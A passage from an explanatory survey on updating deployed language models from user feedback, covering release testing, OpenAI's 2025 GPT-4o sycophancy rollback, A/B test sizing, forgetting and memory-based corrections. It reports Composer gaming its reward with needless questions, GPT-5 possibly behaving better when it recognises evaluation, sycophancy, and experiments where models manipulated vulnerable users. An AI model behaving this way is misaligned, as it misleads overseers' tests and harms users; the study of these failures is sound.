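Real conversations otherwise produced smaller gains. Ministral3-14B improved by about 4 points on explicit instructions and 2.5 on general requests, but only about 1 point on new requests from the same source as its training data. Feedback quality probably explains some of this. In the simulated data, 97% of tasks came with feedback that was relevant, specific and possible to act on, compared with 50% in the real data. The gap was almost as large when Li and colleagues compared similar kinds of task, so methods tested only on simulated users will probably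 produce smaller gains with real ones.

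## Checking each new version and catching failures

Cursor's Composer learned to protect its reward by asking needless questions, so a higher reward doesn't prove that a new version is better. Developers need evidence from outside the training process. They usually collect it in the order below, starting with quick tests on fixed questions and ending with real use.

| Check | Failures it can reveal | Failures it can miss |
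|---|---|---|
| Regression tests, which repeat the same questions for every version | Lost abilities and old faults that have returned | Faults that no question covers |
| Behaviour tests, including safety tests | Known kinds of harmful or dishonest answer | New kinds, and behaviour that appears only outside tests |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Odd tone or poor judgment that no test measures | Rare faults, and faults that develop over weeks |
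| A/B test with a small share of users | Changes in users' ratings and habits | Harms that users like or don't notice, and small or rare effects |
| Staged release to more and more users | Faults that appear only with many users or unusual requests | Slow harms, and faults in groups that the early stages leave out |
| Monitoring after release | Rare faults and unexpected uses | Faults that leave no trace in the signals the developer records |

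If monitoring reveals a serious fault, the developer can roll back to the previous version. This stops the fault but leaves ratings of the faulty version's responses in the data pool. Unless the developer removes them, they will help train the next reward model.

If regression tests allow a drop of up to one point from the previous version, a model could lose ten points over ten releases without failing a test, so it makes sense to compare each version with a fixed, much older one too. Chance can hide small losses. On 1,000 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 80% will usually score between 77.5% and 82.5%. Flawed questions can also lower a score. When GPT-5.5 got a low score for hateful content in 2026, OpenAI traced it to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

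A different weakness of behaviour tests is that a model may act differently when it isn't being tested. In 14% of samples in Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 showed awareness that its alignment was being evaluated. Apollo could not rule out that the model behaved better in the tests than it would elsewhere.

Using real users' requests makes a test more like ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used people's conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking to estimate how often the new model's answers would break each content policy. The estimate for harassment was about 47 answers in 100,000, before any other safeguards. In OpenAI's earlier research, this kind of estimate could predict whether a new model would cause a very large increase in policy violations.

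Experts who test a model by hand can notice a fault that nobody has defined, but they can read only so many answers. If they see no failures in 500 conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a fault that affected 0.6% of them would reach 3 million people a week. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

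A staged release exposes fewer people to a fault, but the first users may not be typical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a first stage limited, at the US government's request, to a small group of trusted partners. Such partners may be good at finding technical faults, but they can't show how the general public will use the model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released the update over two days, starting on 24 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy.

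OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. People who rate advice as soon as they read it don't yet know whether it will work. The second, published on 2 May, explains that the update combined several changes, including new ways to use user feedback, fresher data and adjustments to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

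One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It has not published the reward weights, but an invented example shows how two changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher.

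- With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.8 to 0.4.
- If the weight on thumbs rises to 0.3, the candid answer still wins, by 0.7 to 0.6.
- If the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2 but a second change increases the flattering answer's lead in thumbs to 2.5 points, the candid answer wins by 0.8 to 0.5.
- With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.7.

The two accounts leave some doubt about how new the thumbs reward was. The first describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second describes them as an additional signal introduced in this update. OpenAI may have used the ratings less directly before the update.

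The GPT-4o update generally did well in offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed questions before release, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The company gave the good test results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update.

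By Sunday 27 April, early use had shown that the model was not behaving as OpenAI intended, so OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and rolled the model back on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the people who had tried the model. OpenAI largely agreed. It promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good, to add sycophancy to its release tests, and to sometimes give volunteers an early version. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had said little about this one because it expected the effects to be small.

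A more basic flaw in the A/B test was that it counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had partly trained the model to earn. If users reward flattery, the same bias affects both the training and the test, so a good result is weak evidence of quality. Testing with more users would have measured approval more precisely without removing the bias.

### Sycophancy since the rollback

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a reward that penalised sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the offline sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The offline result is weaker evidence than the A/B tests because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score to train the model. According to the card, system prompts are easy to change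 but affect answers less than further training does, which helps explain why OpenAI followed its Sunday-night system-prompt patch with a rollback.

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a test for emotional reliance on its chatbot. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts made responses 65% to 80% less likely to fall short of the company's standards.

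Many users disliked the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts complaints that GPT-5 was "neutered" and had lost its rapport with them. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, and in October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a version with a personality more like the one people had enjoyed. Reducing sycophancy may therefore worsen some of a developer's user metrics.

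Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found little sign that people want more sycophancy than chatbots already show. Their 1,500 participants rated a chatbot prompted to be more sycophantic as slightly less useful than the ordinary one. The researchers also sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and this tendency had shown no significant trend since 2024.

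Even so, participants who initially leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after talking to the ordinary chatbot than participants without a chatbot did. The more sycophantic version removed almost all of this benefit. A sycophancy score and a measure of harm can therefore give different results, and a developer needs both. However, the participants were making decisions in an economics experiment, which is very different from confiding in a chatbot every night.

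*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that three families of open models were already sycophantic before training on human preferences, which researchers usually blame for sycophancy. The study compared copies that the developers had released after each stage of training, using three benchmarks that measured whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, adopts the user's opinions, and protects the user's self-image. After supervised fine-tuning, the models had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

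This doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, because the open models' preference stage used DPO or a related method rather than reinforcement learning on ratings from a live product. It does suggest measuring sycophancy after every stage. In OLMo 3, one of the three families, agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

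A model that corrects a false claim at first may give in when the user insists, so Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user send five messages, adapting each one to the model's replies. They scored sycophancy and appropriate empathy separately. The models they tested either yielded to sustained pressure or, when instructed to put accuracy first, became cold and dismissive. A test that measured only sycophancy would score that second result as an improvement. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) adds that results from a model's API may not hold for its chat interface, so developers should test the product people use.

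*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes repeated updates to chatbots in a live product, supports OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o failure. The team trained models to predict thumbs-up ratings, and the predictions tracked the main reward model's scores well. But training the chatbots directly on these predictions caused problems, partly because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common. The team now uses the predictions only as additional scores when choosing among several finished answers.

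### How many users an A/B test needs

Even an A/B test that measures the right thing can be too small. Suppose 10% of users send a dissatisfied follow-up, and a new version reduces this by 3.13% in relative terms, the change Cursor reported for Composer. The rate falls from 10% to 9.687%, a difference of only 0.313 percentage points. A common rule of thumb for the number of interactions needed in each arm of the test is

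$$
n \approx \frac{16\,p\,(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.00313^2} \approx 147{,}000,
$$

where $p$ is the current rate and $\delta$ is the difference the developer wants to detect. The 16 is $2(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, or 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions don't differ, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, called its power. Without the rounding and with both rates in the formula, the answer is about 142,000.

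With 10,000 interactions per arm, the test would detect this difference only about 11% of the time. An increase in dissatisfaction of the same size would be equally easy to miss. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many interactions, because the number required is proportional to $1/\delta^2$.

The calculation also assumes that interactions are independent, but one user's reactions tend to be correlated because some people are easier to please than others. If each user contributes ten interactions and the correlation between one user's reactions is 0.1, the required sample size rises by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$, to about 279,000 interactions per arm.

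Rare harms require far larger tests. At the harassment rate OpenAI estimated for GPT-5.4 Thinking, detecting a 10% relative increase would take about 3.4 million answers per arm. This is one reason developers run offline tests on difficult requests, which produce failures often enough to count.

When an offline test and an A/B test disagree, the size of each matters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports on an August update to ChatGPT and includes a test with simulated users designed to draw out bad answers. The scores below are the share of the model's messages that complied with policy.

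| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.6% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 96.5% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The share of messages that broke the self-harm policy tripled between June and August, from 3.3% to 9.9%, and OpenAI found the increase statistically significant. It didn't see this in its online tests, so it released the model and said it would keep monitoring. The release may have been reasonable, since the August version still did better than the May one and the test was deliberately hard. But the card doesn't give the size of the online tests, so readers can't tell whether they were large enough to detect such an increase.

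Averages also hide harm to small groups. Suppose a new version doubles dissatisfaction from 10% to 20%, but only among the 2% of users in a crisis. The overall rate rises to just 10.2%, and detecting that increase takes about 360,000 users per arm. If the developer can identify the users in a crisis, about 200 of them per arm are enough, which means recruiting about 10,000 users per arm. If these users like the harmful answers, a larger test won't help, because their ratings will improve.

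### Models that learn to exploit some users

Williams and colleagues deliberately created this last problem in experiments where another language model played the user. The simulated users asked for support with temptations such as gambling, help with a booking, advice on trying something risky, or views on politics. The model playing the user also rated the replies from 1 to 10, and the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.

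Researchers trained a Llama 3 model on labels from simulated users with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which uses single answers labeled good or bad instead of pairs of answers to the same request. When every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to give such answers within a few rounds.

The model harmed the 2% of users who rewarded it for encouraging them to give in, yet gave the rest good advice, because targeting those users increased its reward. Let $g$ be the reward gained by encouraging one of these users, and $l$ the reward lost by encouraging anyone else. If the model treats everyone alike, it gains from harmful advice only if $0.02g > 0.98l$, so $g$ has to be more than 49 times $l$. If it can identify the susceptible users, it gains whenever $g$ is positive, because it can give everyone else good advice. The other 98% of users therefore offer little protection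 when the model can tell users apart. The model learned to target susceptible users even when their descriptions didn't call them gullible.

Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. To filter out harmful conversations before training, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini with four methods:

- a general instruction to look for harm;
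- a written set of principles;
- a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off;
- the general instruction again, with the removed conversations used as bad examples.

No method was clearly best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. That behaviour is harder to catch because doubts about travelling in bad weather can look like ordinary advice.

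Standard tests mostly failed to detect the damage. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original. Mixing in safety data improved the benchmark scores without fixing the behaviour, so a developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the safety data was working. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer can do.

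The experiments used no real users, and some conditions were artificial, such as a booking tool that failed every time. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens in commercial products. The researchers also found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights, so it was not limited to one small model.

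Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, found related behaviour in newer models without any extra training. They put a hidden sales goal in the system prompts of 15 models, telling each to promote an option it would not normally recommend. In one example, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the goal, the assistant always recommended the refund. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

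Of the 15 models, 12 used customers' distress or financial strain to promote the hidden goal. Across the nine open models, mentioning financial strain made this exploitation 10.4 percentage points more common than saying money was no problem. GPT-6.1 Sol was the clear exception and promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. The study suggests that most current models can already recognise and exploit a customer's vulnerability, so feedback training would not have to teach them how. It doesn't show that user feedback leads to manipulation in practice, because the system prompt supplied the goal.

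Monitoring for this is difficult. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that identified exploitative sales pitches with 79% accuracy from the reply alone, while general-purpose models acting as judges averaged at most 62%. The detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. A transcript also can't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore uses experiments with participants in the US, the UK and India to measure how often a model tries to manipulate people and, separately, how much it changes what they believe and do.

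### Forgetting over repeated rounds

A new version can also fail by losing an ability the old one had. Training on new examples changes weights also used for other tasks, so each round can damage earlier abilities or undo earlier corrections. As a small example, Llama 2 became worse at rhyming.

Researchers often measure this as backward transfer. Let $a_{t,i}$ be the model's score on task $i$ after round $t$, with one new task in each round. After $T$ rounds,

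$$
\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(a_{T,i} - a_{i,i}\big).
$$

A backward transfer of −10 means that scores on earlier tasks have fallen by an average of 10 points since the model learned them. The average can hide one severe loss behind several small gains, so the score for each task matters too. Backward transfer also covers only what the rounds taught, so developers need general benchmarks for abilities from pretraining. A simple way to check that corrections last is to add a regression test for each fault they fix and run it on every later version.

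*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports backward transfer, the effect of later training on performance in earlier tasks. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights scored −13.93 after supervised fine-tuning on one task after another. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes material from earlier tasks into later training. The study replayed answers the model had written itself, which improved the score to −0.65 with a replay budget of 10%. With a budget of 1%, the score was −2.29, about 46% less forgetting than with ordinary replay.

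The benefit of training on a model's own answers may also explain why reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming. To keep differences in training length from skewing the results, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left scores on the unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially, most of all after training on mathematics.

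Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour less. It starts from answers the model already gives and makes the successful ones more likely, whereas supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards someone else's answers, which it might never have written. Suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 40%, an equally correct answer B with probability 10%, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Keeping only its correct answers gives A 80% and B 20%, and the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is

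$$
0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.1} = \log 2 \approx 0.69.
$$

If the training examples all happen to use B, supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards giving B every time. The divergence is then $\log(1/0.1)$, or about 2.3. Both models are always right, but the second has moved much further from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward reaches the fully successful policy closest to the original.

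Several experiments support this explanation. In a small image-recognition task, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, far more than the size of the weight change. Divergence measured in the opposite direction from the example above predicted forgetting best, but both directions worked well. In the same task, the researchers could calculate which correct labels would change the model's outputs least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of training answers seems to matter more than the algorithm.

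They also tested whether the benefit came from learning from mistakes, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning doesn't do. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers retained old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that used both good and bad answers from outside sources forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached the same conclusion about on-policy data. It also found that slightly outdated answers can help, such as those the model wrote at the start of each pass through the data. This is useful for developers who work in batches and can't collect new answers after every update. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which examines the limits of on-policy self-distillation, describes a growing body of work in which reinforcement learning reduces forgetting.

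Developers can measure KL divergence on the new task during training without testing old abilities, so it could give an early warning of forgetting with little extra work. In the language-model experiments, however, it explained only 71% of the variation in forgetting, which is too little for it to replace regression tests. Those experiments also used moderately sized models and tasks with checkable answers, not human preferences. Another reason for caution is that a much stronger KL penalty did not restore the scores InstructGPT lost to its alignment tax.

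## Changing behaviour without retraining

A developer who corrects a model by adding text to its input avoids the forgetting that fine-tuning can cause, and can undo the correction by deleting that text. But the correction works only if the relevant text is in the input when it applies and the model follows it.

There are three common ways to supply that text. A developer can edit the system prompt. A program can store corrections separately and insert only those that resemble the current question. Or the model can keep and revise notes on its own work.

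### Editing the prompt

To correct a prompt by hand, a developer adds an instruction to fix the fault, runs the new prompt on test questions and releases it if the answers improve. The tests should include questions the old prompt handled well, to catch side effects such as Gemini 3 Flash objecting to sound questions about cancer.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automate this work. Their program starts with a simple prompt and a set of example tasks, some of which it reserves for comparing prompts. It then repeats these steps:

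1. Choose a prompt from the pool of candidates, which at first contains only the original.
2. Run the model with that prompt on a few tasks, and record its reasoning, its score and any written feedback, such as an error message.
3. Give all of this to a language model and ask it to write a better prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same tasks. If the score improves, add the prompt to the pool and test it on the reserved tasks.

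During the search, the program chooses which prompt to revise from those that achieve the top score on at least one reserved task, favouring those that lead on many. This can keep a prompt with a mediocre average in the search, which is useful because it may contain the only instruction that solves a certain kind of problem. On four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always revising the prompt with the best average raised it by 6.1. When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best average on the reserved tasks.

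The HotpotQA benchmark has questions that need facts from several documents. The model searches once, reads a summary of what it found and writes a second search query. The original prompt only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini is about a page long, with instructions to avoid rephrasing the question and to search for whatever is still missing. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. The score rose from 38 to 69.

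Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2 and Qwen3-8B's from 45.2 to 54.9. Qwen3-8B's average was about six points higher with GEPA than with reinforcement learning. Prompts written for Qwen3-8B also worked on GPT-4.1 Mini, averaging 62.0. A trained adapter can't move between models like this because it fits only the weights it was trained with.

The search can still choose a prompt that makes the model perform worse. A variant of GEPA that also combines parts of different prompts lowered Qwen3-8B's score for following instructions from 36.9 to 28.2, even though the prompt it chose had scored best on the reserved tasks. The experiments relied on automated feedback. Agrawal and colleagues note that the program could instead use people's written explanations of their ratings, which would make it a way of learning from human feedback, but they don't report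 testing this.

### The Revision Transformer

A system prompt applies the same text to every question and becomes unwieldy with thousands of corrections. Friedrich and colleagues' Revision Transformer inserts only the corrections relevant to each question.

It finds them with an embedding model, which converts a sentence into a long list of numbers called a vector. Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For a question $q$ and a stored correction $r$ with vectors $e_q$ and $e_r$, the system calculates the cosine similarity

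$$
\text{sim}(q, r) = \frac{e_q \cdot e_r}{\lVert e_q \rVert \, \lVert e_r \rVert},
$$

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. It then collects every correction in the store $\mathcal{R}$ whose similarity exceeds a threshold $t$:

$$
C = \{\, r \in \mathcal{R} \;:\; \text{sim}(q, r) > t \,\}.
$$

If this set contains more than $c$ corrections, the system keeps the $c$ most similar. It puts them before the question and passes the combined text to the language model. If the set is empty, the system displays a message that it found nothing relevant and prompts the user for a correction to store. The user can also add, change or remove an entry after a wrong answer. The main experiments used $t = 0.875$ and $c = 1$, so each question received at most one correction.

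Suppose a user has stored the sentence "Aircrafts pollute the environment."

| Question | Similarity | Answer without the correction | Answer with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do aircrafts pollute the environment? | 0.94 | No | Yes, they are a major source of air pollution |
| Are aircrafts bad for the environment? | 0.90 | No, they are good for it | Yes |
| What is the fastest option to travel to New York? | 0.69 | A direct flight | To fly |

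With a threshold of 0.875, the system inserts the correction for both questions about the environment but not for the one about New York. A threshold of 0.92 would exclude the question about whether aircraft are bad for the environment, which needs the correction just as much.

Friedrich and colleagues ran this example without a threshold, so the model received the sentence about pollution before the New York question. It still gave essentially the same answer. They take this as a sign that a language model can filter out irrelevant corrections itself, though three hand-picked questions are weak evidence for that.

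The threshold also determines when the system prompts the user for a correction. At 0.875, it would do so for its answer about the fastest way to New York, although that answer was fine. A missing match shows only that nobody has stored anything similar, but the paper treats it as a sign that the model is uncertain. With a nearly empty store, the system would interrupt the user on almost every question.

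### What its results show

The researchers tested the system on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a large collection of moral questions and judgments. The language model was T0, and its weights stayed fixed throughout. Accuracy is the share of generated answers that took the same position as the dataset, such as approving or disapproving of an action.

| Entries in the store | Where they came from | Accuracy |
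|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 63% |
| 398,468 | The full training set | 86% |
| 29,825 | Training examples that led to correct answers on validation questions | 86% |
| 32,912 | The 29,825, plus validation examples the store did not yet handle | 91% |

The method works when the store contains a close match, and accuracy rose with the similarity of the retrieved entry. The system also improved other language models. Accuracy rose from 67% to 82% for a version of Bloom with 3 billion weights, and from 71% to 90% for one with 176 billion. The small model with the store was more accurate than the large one without it.

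The results are weaker evidence about learning from users, because the researchers used the dataset's own examples as simulated feedback instead of collecting corrections from people. They selected the store's 29,825 entries from almost 400,000 by checking which ones produced correct answers on labelled questions. A user adding corrections as mistakes appear can't make that selection, so the size of the store doesn't show that a small amount of feedback is enough. Writing 29,825 corrections would also take one person more than eight years at ten a day.

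The test questions also resembled the stored ones unusually closely. Even with the smaller store, about 35,000 of the 40,000 test questions had a stored entry above the threshold. In real use, people are unlikely to repeat their earlier questions this closely.

The rise from 86% to 91% is harder to explain. It amounts to 2,000 more correct answers on 40,000 test questions, but the extra entries provided matches for only about 3,000 questions that had none. If the base model was already right on 63% of those, better answers to the rest could add at most about 1,100. Either the base model did unusually badly on those questions, or the new entries also replaced poor matches for other questions. The second explanation seems likely, since the researchers chose the new entries from examples that the store was getting wrong.

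The paper's tables compare the language model with a store only to the same model without one. None includes a fine-tuned model, so the results can't show whether fine-tuning T0 on the same 398,468 examples would have done better or worse. Friedrich and colleagues discuss Delphi, which other researchers had fine-tuned on this kind of moral data, but they give no score for it. They offer arguments against fine-tuning rather than experimental results. One argument is that adapters need a careful search for the right settings, yet they say that $t$ and $c$ also "require a careful selection".

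The experiment also leaves out the moral disagreement between people that motivated it. Every simulated user shares the dataset's judgments, which one fine-tuned model could in principle learn. A test of personalisation would need users who give opposite corrections to the same question, each with a separate store.

### Correcting a misunderstood question

The user of a Revision Transformer has to recognise a bad answer and supply a better view. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) gives the user the easier task of correcting GPT-3's interpretation of the question, which the model outputs along with its answer.

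For example, a user asks which word is similar to "good", and GPT-3 replies that the homophone of "good" is "wood". The user can spot the mistake without knowing any synonyms. They explain that "similar to" means "with a similar meaning", and the system stores this explanation with the question. When someone later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the system finds the earlier question and adds the explanation to the prompt, and GPT-3 answers "amazed". As in the Revision Transformer, a similarity threshold keeps out unrelated entries.

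A program again simulated the users, supplying the correct interpretation from the dataset when GPT-3 made a mistake. In some runs, it did so only half of the time, to imitate people who don't bother to reply. The share of questions about word meanings and sounds that GPT-3 interpreted correctly rose from 37% to 98%, and accuracy on scrambled words rose from 77% to 90%. Most of the improvement came within about 300 questions. These tasks suit the method well because each has only five kinds of request, phrased in different ways, so one explanation can prevent mistakes on many later questions.

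A simpler method put as many recent corrections as possible into every prompt, without searching for relevant ones. It reached 80% on word meanings and sounds and 91% on scrambled words. Retrieval therefore helped a lot on one task and not at all on the other, although the simpler method's prompts cost about three times as much.

Ethical questions were harder. When the feedback named one of ten moral categories, such as loyalty or harm, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 60.0%. When it was a free-form principle, accuracy rose from 34.4% to 45.2%, and this gain depended heavily on the method used to search for stored feedback. The search is difficult because two situations can involve the same principle but share almost no words, such as filling in a false time sheet and telling your parents you are studying when you are at a party, which both involve lying to authority. Searching with an ordinary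 embedding model raised accuracy only to 38.5%. To reach 45.2%, the researchers trained a separate model to predict the feedback, then searched for stored feedback resembling the prediction. The best version therefore needed some training, although GPT-3's weights never changed.

Friedrich and colleagues criticise Madaan and colleagues' work for assuming unlimited memory and context length, and say that their own system, the Revision Transformer, suits sparse feedback better. The reported results don't clearly support the claim about sparse feedback. Madaan and colleagues got large gains on simple tasks from a few hundred questions, while the smallest store reported for the Revision Transformer has almost 30,000 entries.

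### Notes that the model revises itself

A system can keep storing separate corrections without drawing any general lesson from them. Some systems therefore let the model write its own notes after each task and read them before the next.

In a simple version, the model rewrites all its notes each time. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Context Engineering* that this can fail suddenly, a problem they call context collapse. In one run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens after 60 steps, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote them in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes.

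Notes can also lose details gradually. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of an instruction never to access a company's live database directly. If a user mentions it only once, it may survive the first summary but disappear by the third, because summaries tend to drop rare details, even important ones.

ACE, the system that Zhang and colleagues propose, adds to a "playbook" of short, numbered entries instead of rewriting it. The same language model plays three roles. The Generator attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it. The Reflector draws lessons from the attempt and its outcome. The Curator turns those lessons into new entries. An ordinary program, not a language model, then adds the new entries to the playbook, updates the counts of how often each entry helped or did harm, and removes near-duplicates. An old entry therefore stays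 word for word until it is individually changed or removed.

The researchers tested ACE on AppWorld, where a model carries out tasks in simulated apps such as email and payments. DeepSeek-V3.1's average score rose from 42.4 to 59.4 when the Reflector had access to the correct solutions, and to 57.2 when it had access only to the results of running the model's code. On the standard test set, ACE improved the average by 17.0 points when it added playbook entries one at a time, but by only 3.6 when the model rewrote the whole playbook at each step.

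GEPA reached 46.4 on AppWorld in the same study. Zhang and colleagues argue that prompt searches favour short, general instructions and discard details that a model needs. Agrawal and colleagues consider short prompts an advantage and found that the better search methods tended to produce them. Much of this disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Working with an unfamiliar set of apps requires many small facts about them, while HotpotQA mostly requires a good search strategy, and Zhang and colleagues accept that it benefits more from concise instructions. On a test of writing database queries, the two methods scored almost the same, with 52.9 for ACE and 52.2 for GEPA.

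The quality of a model's notes depends on the feedback behind them. Without reliable feedback, a model can record a wrong guess as a lesson and then follow it. On AppWorld, the model can learn from a program crash even without a correct solution, but labelling terms in financial documents provides no such signal. When ACE updated its notes without access to correct answers, its accuracy on the labelling task fell from 70.7% to 67.3%, though its accuracy on financial calculations rose from 67.5% to 78.5%. An older system that rewrites its notes got worse at both tasks.

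### Learning from verdicts and corrections at work

Businesses often get feedback of uneven quality. They may learn only that a customer's problem wasn't solved, or an expert may explain what the model should have done. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much a model with fixed weights could improve from each kind of feedback.

The experiment used 97 banking tasks. In each, the model talks to a customer played by another language model, searches about 700 policy documents, and makes changes in a database. The model succeeds if the database ends up in exactly the right state. It went through all 97 tasks four times, for 388 conversations in total.

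After a conversation, the model wrote notes based on one of two kinds of feedback. In the verdict condition, it learned only whether it had succeeded. It could record a successful action as a rule, but after a failure it could record only what to avoid, because it didn't know the right answer. In the correction condition, it also received the full sequence of correct actions after a failure, and wrote a rule of the form "when the customer does this, do that". A program rejected rules that omitted important details, such as the exact name of a credit card.

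| Model and feedback | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no notes | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no notes | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 62 |

Without notes, Mistral never solved 84 of the tasks. It solved 22 of these at least once when given corrections, but only 5 when given verdicts. A verdict can help the model repeat a success, but it contains no information about how to do a task the model has never solved.

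Solutions learned from corrections were less stable than those learned from verdicts. After solving a task, Mistral solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time with verdicts, but only 65% with corrections. Without notes, the rate was 61% because some tasks were easy for it, so 65% is little evidence of reliable memory. Corrections probably helped the model solve harder tasks, but only some of the time.

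An obvious objection is that the model met the same 97 tasks four times, and the correction gave it the answer. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaved differently each time, so the model had to recognise the situation. They also had Mistral and Claude read each other's notes. Mistral reached 28.9% with Claude's notes, compared with 23.7% on its own fourth attempt, and Claude reached 31.4% with Mistral's notes. The notes therefore contain information that a different model can use.

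But these tests used the same tasks too. The first attempts are better evidence of whether corrections help with new tasks. When the model first tried the later tasks, its store already held lessons from many others, so general lessons should have helped. With corrections, Mistral solved 9 tasks on the first attempt, against 6 without notes, and Claude solved 26, against 22. Both differences could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that each banking task depends on its own rule, so few lessons from one task apply to another. The study is good evidence that stored corrections help when a situation recurs, but almost no evidence that they help in new situations.

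The feedback was also free of errors. Real verdicts would sometimes be wrong, and the model would record the wrong ones as rules too. Each condition ran only once, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

### Corrections that never arrive or have no effect

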